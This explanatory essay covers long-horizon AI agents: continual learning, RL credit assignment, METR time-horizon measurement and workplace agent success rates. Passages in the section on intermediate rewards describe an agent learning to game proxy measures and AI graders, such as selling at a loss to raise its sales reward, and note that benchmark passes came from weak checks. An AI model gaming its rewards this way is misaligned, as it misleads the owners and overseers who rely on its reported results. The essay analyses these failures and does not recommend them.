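The remaining place to keep a lesson is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Knowledge in the weights needs no retrieval and takes up no context. But developers normally freeze the weights before release, so an agent that has run the company for two years has the same weights as on its first day. Continual learning would make lasting changes to the weights as the agent learns on the job. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages older skills. Another is that a wrong lesson in the weights is much harder to find and delete than a wrong note.

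In a 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, its host, Dwarkesh Patel, argued that the lack of continual learning is a "huge huge problem". A model helping Patel with an essay gave good suggestions after seeing a few paragraphs rewritten, but lost that understanding when the session ended. A coding agent often reversed a hard-won improvement after its context was condensed into a summary, because the summary didn't explain the reason for the change. Patel compared relying on written notes to teaching the saxophone by having each student try once and write instructions for the next beginner. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar jobs as well as people do by 2032.

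Replies to the post disputed both its predicted date and its account of what holds AI back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, gave even odds of reaching the milestone by the end of 2028 because he expected AI to speed up AI research. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that people learn at work by noticing what went well and adjusting, and that RL can imitate this. In his view, AI differs from people only in degree, because it judges its own work less reliably and needs more examples. He added that AI failed at many tasks for reasons other than an inability to learn on the job.

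Others think models can retain much of what they need through notes and long contexts. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicted that these would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models got better at using them. The coding results with frequent summaries support this, at least where files hold most of what matters. The saxophone comparison also understates how useful notes can be, since a model can act on written advice that would be useless to a beginner. The disagreement is about how much of a job can be written down. A note can include an instruction to check a supplier's invoices twice, but it may not be able to convey a feel for which complaints mean that a hotel is about to leave.

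Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and that Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved satisfactorily in 2026.

Patel has since changed the forecast but still identifies the same problem. In August 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still held that an AI that could only carry notes between sessions couldn't do whole jobs as well as people. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, because automated AI research would supply the missing abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be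 my video editor". The example also shows how much AI can do without learning on the job.

Some models can already edit weights directly. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights changed some of its own weights and raised its accuracy on new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Both experiments used maths, where answers are easy to grade, while the company's agent would have to learn from ambiguous results.

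### How much the harness contributes

Since the harness writes the summaries and fetches the notes, some of an agent's ability to handle long tasks comes from the harness rather than the model. Researchers measure its share by running one model in several harnesses. The table uses results on versions of SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026):

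| Model | Worst harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 12% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% |

The two largest gaps come from comparing a harness made for coding with a general-purpose one. When all the harnesses suit the task, the differences can be tiny. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models in three coding harnesses on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The model's share is small partly because the three models were similarly capable. The harness had a larger effect on token use, with Kimi K3 using twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026) found that the harness had a modest effect on the quality of investment-banking work and a large effect on running time.

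A poor harness can therefore make a good model perform badly, but switching between good harnesses makes little difference on tasks like these. *When Agents Fail* (2026) adds that changing the harness can reverse which of two models looks better, so no single harness is best for every model. But in most of these tests, the agent works for hours at most and can reread its files. Over three years, the harness would determine which of the owners' instructions the model sees again, so it could matter much more.

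## Training on results that arrive late

A harness can keep reminding an agent of its instructions, but the skill to carry them out has to come from training. In RL, an agent learns from results, and the owners of the kitchen equipment company will know the result only after three years. If the company has made a profit by then, it will have done so after about 150,000 actions, some of which helped, some of which did harm, and most of which made no difference. Researchers call the problem of working out which actions caused a result *credit assignment*.

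### One reward for every action

The usual way to train a policy is the policy gradient. After an attempt of H steps, the training algorithm changes the network's weights in the direction

(R − b) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_H)

Here R is the reward at the end, and b is a baseline, often the average reward of other attempts at the same task. Each u is the change that would make one of the agent's actions more likely. Every action in an attempt becomes more likely if R − b is positive and less likely if it is negative. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, gives the example of a wrong tool call at turn 3, where the dozens of correct actions that follow get the same penalty as the mistake.

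The method works anyway, given enough attempts. An irrelevant action, such as the choice of greeting in an email, appears about equally often in good and bad attempts, so its credits and penalties cancel. A useful action appears more often in good ones. But if a decision raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%, distinguishing its effect from luck takes about 40,000 attempts, half with the decision and half without. If the decision adds ten percentage points, about 400 attempts are enough.

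*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) calculates that longer attempts make the update noisier, with its variance growing roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Each u is partly random, and because the random parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up. This assumes that the terms are of similar size at every step and that the spread of rewards stays the same as attempts get longer. If so, training on 1,000-step attempts takes about ten times as many attempts as training on 100-step ones to reduce the noise to the same level.

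The noise can also grow faster. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), the same action can lead to very different final rewards depending on what happens afterwards, and the variance of those rewards can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This is possible when the reward is a sum of money that compounds, but it can't continue for long when the reward is pass-or-fail, because the variance of a number that is always 0 or 1 never exceeds 0.25.

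Crediting each action only with the rewards that come after it can reduce the noise, since an action can't have caused earlier rewards. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) shows that this roughly halves the noise from rewards if every step has its own random reward. But it doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, because that reward comes after every action.

### At most one bit per attempt

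A pass-or-fail result also contains little information. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the result of one attempt provides on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This comes to 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits when it is 10%, and 0.08 bits when it is 1%, because a failure that everyone expected is hardly news. The length of the attempt doesn't appear in the formula.

Ord applied this to language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A model that learns to predict text gets at most 16 bits of information from each token early in training and about 3 bits later. A model that learns only whether its finished answer was right gets at most one bit for the whole attempt, as the company's agent would after three years. If the model writes 10,000 tokens first, that is at most 0.0001 bits per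 token. Ord guessed that an attempt at a task that takes a person an hour and a half would need about a million tokens, which leaves a millionth of a bit per token. He concluded that the move from text prediction to RL had cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Ord also gives reasons why this may matter less than it seems. These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from ordinary text. A bit about whether a plan worked is usually more useful than a bit about the wording of a hasty online comment. Developers can also grade partial success. The company's profit in dollars is more informative than a pass or fail, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a score. RL also starts from a model that already knows a great deal, and choosing the best of 1,000 strategies it knows takes only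 about 10 bits in principle.

In a second essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's benchmark data that developers need 10,000 times more computing power for RL to match the gain from using 100 times more when the model answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data on RL scaling are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. The point about cost doesn't address the argument about information, but scarce information alone doesn't explain poor scaling. If RL were always 10,000 times less informative than text prediction, each tenfold increase in computing power could still bring the same gain as the last. The gain from each increase would shrink because of scarce information only if information became scarcer during training, as it does when attempts get longer.

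### The calendar problem

More computing power can't shorten the wait for a result that takes a year to arrive. An agent can try a one-minute task 10,000 times in about a week, even in a single environment. If the task is to run a company for a year, 10,000 attempts would take a year even if they all ran at once, which would require 10,000 companies.

One year would also allow only one round of learning. RL alternates between making attempts and updating the policy, so that each round starts from a better agent. If developers split the 10,000 attempts into 100 rounds of 100 and run the attempts within each round in parallel, training takes under two hours for the one-minute task and a century for the one-year task.

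The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* lists founding a company, leading a political campaign and fighting a war among the tasks that an AI can't practise a billion times a day in a data centre. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind but was speaking personally, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that he expected developers to use RL on attempts lasting "a week or a month at most".

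### Cotra's horizon-length argument

In 2020 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra tried to include this difficulty in an estimate of the computing power needed to train an AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's. Her report, known as Bio Anchors, defined the *effective horizon length* as the amount of data a model must process before it is clear whether a change to the model has improved or worsened its performance. She measured this in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in a second.

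In this framework, training cost is the number of samples multiplied by the horizon and by the computation per subjective second. A horizon a thousand times longer therefore costs a thousand times as much if nothing else changes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, summarised Cotra's estimates in 2022:

| Effective horizon | Equivalent human time | Operations needed | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
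| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | about 10³² | 15% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | about 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | about 10³⁷ | 20% |

Cotra gave the remaining weight to other methods, such as estimating how much computation evolution had used, and to the possibility that every estimate was too low. Training GPT-3, a leading model of the time, had taken about 10²³ operations. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty and put the median date for such an AI at 2050.

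That date now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that Cotra's main mistake was assuming that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. The choice of horizon mattered little, because the forecast barely changes if it uses only a horizon of hours to days. The error in the date therefore isn't evidence against a link between horizon length and training compute.

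In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036, partly because she had come to think that training on short horizons might be enough. The multiplication by horizon length applies to what a model has to learn from long attempts. If it can learn most of what it needs from text and short tasks, long attempts might only have to teach it the rest.

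### Learning before the result arrives

An agent can learn sooner if it has a value function. Suppose the company's agent estimates a 40% chance of reaching the profit target before it signs a new supplier and 46% afterwards. It can credit the signing with six percentage points on the same day. The general formula is

credit = r + γV(after) − V(before)

where r is any immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and V is the value function's estimate. Training also moves V(before) towards r + γV(after), so the value function learns from its own later estimates instead of waiting for the final result. This is called bootstrapping.

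Valuing intermediate progress can greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs to learn from. *The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2026) shows that judging an early decision from complete attempts takes a number of attempts proportional to 1/P, where P is the agent's probability of success after that decision. If a project has four stages and the agent gets through each one a tenth of the time, it finishes the project about once in 10,000 attempts. With an accurate value for reaching each stage, it could learn from around 10 attempts per stage, or 40 in total.

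Li adds that errors in the estimates have to be small relative to the estimates themselves. If one decision gives a 0.1% chance of success and another gives 0.2%, an error of half a percentage point hides the difference, even though the second decision is twice as good. Such accuracy is hardest to get on long tasks, because few attempts reach the end. A value function that has never learned from a completed three-year run can only base its estimates for earlier steps on its own estimates for later ones.

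*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that value estimates are badly biased on long tasks with rare rewards. A common alternative to a value function is to compare each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. But this method gives every action in an attempt the same credit, so it doesn't separate critical actions from irrelevant ones.

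More data doesn't always solve credit assignment. Zhang proves that an agent's records may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose the company's agent cuts prices whenever a rival holds a sale, its records omit the sales, and the company always meets its target. The company might have missed the target without the cuts, or the cuts might have been unnecessary and cutting prices at any other time would have made the company miss it. The records would be identical either way. The agent could find out by returning to the same situation and trying the other action, which is possible in some software but not in a business.

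### Rewarding intermediate steps

Developers can also reward progress along the way. The company's owners might reward monthly sales, customer ratings or on-time deliveries. For work that is harder to measure, they might use a process reward model, a second AI that grades individual steps. Chen and colleagues think researchers generally respond to long tasks by creating signals for the steps, because a single final result becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

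The agent may learn to raise the measure without improving what it was meant to track. Suppose the owners reward sales because higher sales usually mean higher profits. Sales stop being a good guide to profit if the agent tries to increase them regardless of losses. It can sell another $100 of goods by improving a product page, or by selling for $100 a mixer that costs the company $110 to buy and ship. Both earn the same reward, so if selling at a loss works more reliably, training will make it more common. Sales could then rise every month until the company ran out of cash.

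Careful design can prevent some of this. If the agent earns a point each time it fills the warehouse, it can keep collecting points by selling the stock cheaply and buying it again. If it instead gains a point for each unit added and loses one for each unit removed, its total for the attempt, without discounting, is the final stock level minus the starting level. Emptying and refilling the warehouse then earns nothing, but the agent still has a reason to finish with a full warehouse, even if nobody wants the goods.

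AI graders have a similar weakness, since an agent can learn to write what the grader scores highly. Zhang classes their scores as proxies for an action's effect unless researchers check them against what happens when the agent acts differently. Chen and colleagues warn that tests may share the bias of the training rewards if the same assumptions about progress shape both. For example, the agent selling mixers at a loss would score very well on a test that, like its training reward, measured sales.

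Final results can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, the software-repair test, came from weak checks or leaked solutions instead of real repairs. Step rewards add more imperfect measures that the agent can learn to exploit.

### Simulators and human records

A simulator can run a year of trading in minutes, so the agent doesn't have to wait a year for results. It can also return to the same situation as often as the developers like, which lets the agent compare two actions directly. But the agent also learns the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated customers never resent a price rise, the agent will learn to keep raising prices. Software is the easiest case, because an agent can often practise on the same kind of program it will later work on. Even software tasks can include experiments that take hours to run.

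The company could avoid the wait by training its agent on decades of other firms' emails, accounts and plans, because the results are already known. But such records often omit the options a manager considered and rejected. Ord adds that models that learn heavily from human data improve more easily up to the human range than beyond it. Imitation might therefore produce a competent manager that plans no better than people.

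### From short attempts to long ones

Another approach is to start with short attempts and gradually lengthen them. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce machine-learning research papers, which can take more than 12 hours. The model wrote code and ran experiments, and another AI graded the code against a detailed list of requirements, so the model got credit for partial success.

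The model first imitated thousands of attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Liu and colleagues cut these attempts into overlapping pieces that fitted its context window and put the task and the paper at the start of each piece. They then used RL with time limits of two, four and six hours. The table shows scores on PaperBench, a test of reproducing papers:

| Stage of training | Average score (out of 100) |
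|---|---|
| Before training on long attempts | 38.63 |
| After imitation | 55.92 |
| After RL with a 2-hour limit | 57.29 |
| After RL with a 4-hour limit | 58.65 |
| After RL with a 6-hour limit | 62.59 |

Imitation contributed 17 of the 24 points gained. It also raised the average number of turns per attempt from 115 to 733 and the running time from an hour and a half to almost nine hours. The trained model still scored below Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which got 69.75. RL added fewer points, and longer attempts may not explain all of the gain at six hours, because the model had also had more training by then.

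A time limit also caps how far ahead the agent plans. The agent may therefore learn to produce gradable work early, which helps with a research deadline but could harm a company that needs two years to build a new product.

### How far short practice carries

If skills learned on short tasks carried over completely to long ones, developers could train an agent for hours at a time and then trust it with a three-year job. AI Futures Project gives a reason to expect much of this skill to carry over. People handle long projects by dividing them into stages, keeping organised, and learning new skills when they need them. Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook without first practising on other global companies. He programmed a website, then raised money, then hired people. An AI that mastered these general skills might need few new ones to go from one-year projects to ten-year projects.

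But people may be a poor guide to how AI learns. AI Futures Project notes that people need fewer examples than neural networks do, and that hundreds of millions of years of evolution prepared people for long projects.

OpenAI's result on the unit-distance problem is better evidence. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had used ideas from algebraic number theory to disprove mathematicians' long-held belief that square grids were essentially the best arrangement. The model was a general-purpose reasoner that OpenAI hadn't trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. It couldn't have been rewarded earlier for solving an open problem, so it must have applied skills it had learned elsewhere.

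It is less clear that those skills came from short tasks. In July OpenAI said it had trained the model for long-running work, but not how long the training attempts were or what it rewarded. The result may therefore show transfer from one kind of long task to another. The model also needed extra training to remember instructions, which suggests that this ability hadn't fully carried over from shorter runs.

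Ord, however, suspects that RL makes language models highly skilled in the areas developers train them on but improves them less elsewhere. He recalls that at DeepMind, training agents by RL on one Atari game usually made it harder for them to learn another. The unit-distance result counts against a strong version of this view, but a general-purpose model may still have had plenty of practice at mathematics.

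KLong's results on other tests fit Ord's suspicion better. After RL on research papers, the model's success rate at repairing software rose from 60.8% to 62.8%. It solved 8 of 48 hard computer-terminal tasks instead of 7, and its score on a security test rose from 5% to 7.7%. Chance could explain gains this small. The software and terminal tasks were also much shorter than the training task, so they don't test whether short practice helps with long work.

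Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that the length of task an AI can complete depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, predicted that by the end of 2026 AIs would succeed half the time on some software tasks that take people years or even decades, as long as the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. It expected 90% reliability only on tasks that take people hours or days. Easy checking helps developers train an agent on such tasks and lets the agent find its own mistakes as it works. Success on these tasks could therefore come from direct practice or frequent checking as much as from a general skill at long tasks.

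Some skills should carry over well to running the kitchen equipment company, such as checking an invoice, which is the same job in the thirtieth month as in the first. But a six-hour attempt is too short to show how much a broken promise will hurt the company two years later, so the agent would have to learn that from human records or from a simulator that predicts it accurately.

An agent's interest in distant results may not carry over the way its skill does. By default, Shah expects an agent trained on week-long attempts to learn to seek a high score by the end of the week, though he doesn't rule out that its aims would extend further. Such an agent might know how to plan for the third year and still run the company to improve this week's figures.

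## How long a task current AI systems can complete

Researchers can test directly whether training on short attempts has produced agents that can do long tasks. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time or at another stated rate. Its tasks are mostly software work with clear right answers, so records from inside AI companies and trials in which agents run small shops are useful checks on it.

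### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing financial trades run much faster takes eight hours.

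METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, with the same instructions the AI will get. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. When METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the time.

Each model then tries each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results, described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which can be written as

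success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since a task of length h gives 1/(1 + 1). The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and it gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large group of similar ones. Solving for the length at which success is 80% gives

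80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

When Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025, its time horizons were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. Those two points imply a slope of about 0.58, and the curve then predicts:

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
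| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The curve falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the model's horizon at 80% reliability is less than a tenth of its horizon at 50%. The curve also predicts that the model would complete about a fifth of week-long tasks, although METR had no tasks that long.

An AI system with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may complete some of them every time and fail others every time. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its time horizon at the time. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such an agent is more useful to a business than one that fails unpredictably half the time, because the owners can learn which tasks to give it.

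### From one hour to 27

Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which had 228 tasks and more than twice as many that take people eight hours or longer. The table shows estimates from this version:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
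| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

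The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Only the Opus 4.6 row includes METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The new tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time, from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so some of the drop comes from the change in tasks.

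In May 2026, METR measured a time horizon of around 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons. By November, it had harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

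An increase from one hour to 27 hours is about 4.8 doublings. Over the 20 months from March 2025, that is one doubling every four months or a little over, which is close to the reported trend even though METR measured the two figures on different tasks.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and expected the time horizon to reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes another 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take until about September 2027.

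### How exact the figures are

To get a confidence interval, METR draws random samples from its own data, choosing groups of tasks, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task. It refits the curve to each sample and measures how much the horizon varies. The intervals are wide because only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours. They are widest for the best models because, when a model passes nearly every task, only a handful of hard ones determine where its curve falls to 50%.

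The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how sensitive the curve can be to failures on short tasks. The model occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR counted all of those failures as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The failures had made the original curve shallower, which raised its predicted success rate on long tasks.

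The choice of tasks matters even more. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cut the same model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks where the model did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is just good at that kind of work.

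Doubling the length of a task may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for the AIs as tasks that take humans 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the finding doesn't explain the recent growth in time horizons, which has been among longer tasks.

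### Human times that nobody measured

The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. By METR's analysis, 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at eight hours could take two.

Such errors make the best models look better than they are, even if METR overestimates the length of some tasks and underestimates others, because the tasks it lists as longest are more likely to be ones it overestimated. METR's attempt to correct for this lowered the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

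Another correction has the opposite effect. METR's human times leave out failed attempts, and on the longer tasks in the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task is hard, but those hours don't count toward the task's measured length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the failures raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

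The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves, because an error that affects all the tasks equally changes every horizon by the same factor. In ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the human times were treated. The re-analysis couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and progress on them would look slower.

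### Success rates inside AI companies

OpenAI has published figures on how its own researchers use coding agents. The researchers choose these tasks because they need the work done, so the figures avoid some of the artificiality of a test. According to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents' unaided success roughly doubled between March and October on tasks of two to four hours, and nearly tripled on longer ones. Fitting METR's curve to these rates gives a rough time horizon for each month:

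| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The last two rows assume that every task's length is the geometric midpoint of its range, and the 80% figures extrapolate the curve to tasks much shorter than either range covers. If these estimates are roughly right, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The agents got much better at occasionally finishing long tasks, but the length of task they could reliably complete barely increased.

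Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the rate was 69% for communication and 58% for analysis, and that agents still struggled to plan experiments. Work that looked finished often contained mistakes that took people a long time to correct.

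The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted agents' text output by type of work. High-level planning, such as deciding what to work on and where to put resources, made up a minimal share. This is weak evidence about what the agents could do, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, but it fits OpenAI's statement that people still set the research priorities. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had also needed at least one human intervention.

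Google DeepMind has published a similar chart for its own agents, though for only one period. In that chart, the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that are around nine minutes long, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

### Does the benchmark mislead?

Naam argues from these records that METR's chart is "badly misleading" about both AI's current abilities and their growth. After allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, Naam puts OpenAI's 80% time horizon at 16 minutes. Estimates that extend METR's results to the newest models are 33 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 41 times the one for Google. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks' need for tasks that a program can mark, which favours tidy problems over ordinary work. OpenAI's 80% horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than projected.

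Part of the gap arises because METR times contractors who are skilled but new to the code. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repairs to METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. A task that takes a contractor 27 hours might take a maintainer 1.5 to 5.5 hours. The 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's data is within that range, so the benchmark and workplace results may roughly match at 50% success.

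The figures don't agree at 80%. Familiarity could explain a factor of 18 at most, which would still leave OpenAI's figure almost two times too short. If it explains only a factor of 5, OpenAI's figure is nearly seven times too short. The comparison is also indirect, because Naam's benchmark figures come from a rule of thumb that converts a model's general capability score into a time horizon, and this may give longer horizons than METR would have measured.

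Messier work probably explains some of the remainder. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy tasks of the same length, but they improved at similar rates on both. If that holds outside the test, AI systems would take longer to reach a given task length on messy real work, but would improve at a similar rate. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard. None involves other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. The agent running the kitchen equipment company would have to deal with other agents and the consequences of its mistakes every day.

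The workplace figures also have problems. In September OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and sorted tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. The mix of tasks also changes, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that this may explain part of the improvement. Researchers may learn which requests work and stop making the others, which raises the success rate even if the model hasn't improved. They may also give a better model harder problems, which can keep the success rate flat while the model improves.

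So Naam is right that "27 hours" doesn't mean an AI system can reliably finish three days of an employee's work. Marcus makes a similar point about reliability in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, since succeeding half the time is a low bar for most jobs. But the same OpenAI data show that unaided success on long tasks is rising quickly, so they don't support the view that progress is limited to benchmarks.

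### Work without a clear right answer

METR's November tests included tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, and that on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

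Results on ordinary office work are similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on its index of general capability.

The strategy itself can go wrong, as it did in a trial from August 2026. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that received the main question of an unpublished AI paper, thousands of dollars to spend and six days to write their own paper. The researchers behind the unpublished paper reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

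The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after quick checks on poor or made-up data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Their own AI reviews found many of the problems that the experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing work. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

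Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who knew an AI had written them, may have preferred their own approach. But the agents had time, money and accurate criticism, and failed to use them to find a better plan. Getting better at individual steps wouldn't necessarily fix this.

METR has also measured how well agents use a growing budget. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI does better on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, in July 2026, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

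Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best model, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and stronger models have come out since. The results suggest that the tested agents ran out of good ideas before they had spent their budgets, much as the research agents had.

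### Running a shop

Tests in which an agent runs a business come closer to the kitchen equipment company. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, introduced Vending-Bench in February 2025. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Each job is easy, but doing them all consistently for months is hard. The score is the value of the business's cash and unsold stock at the end.

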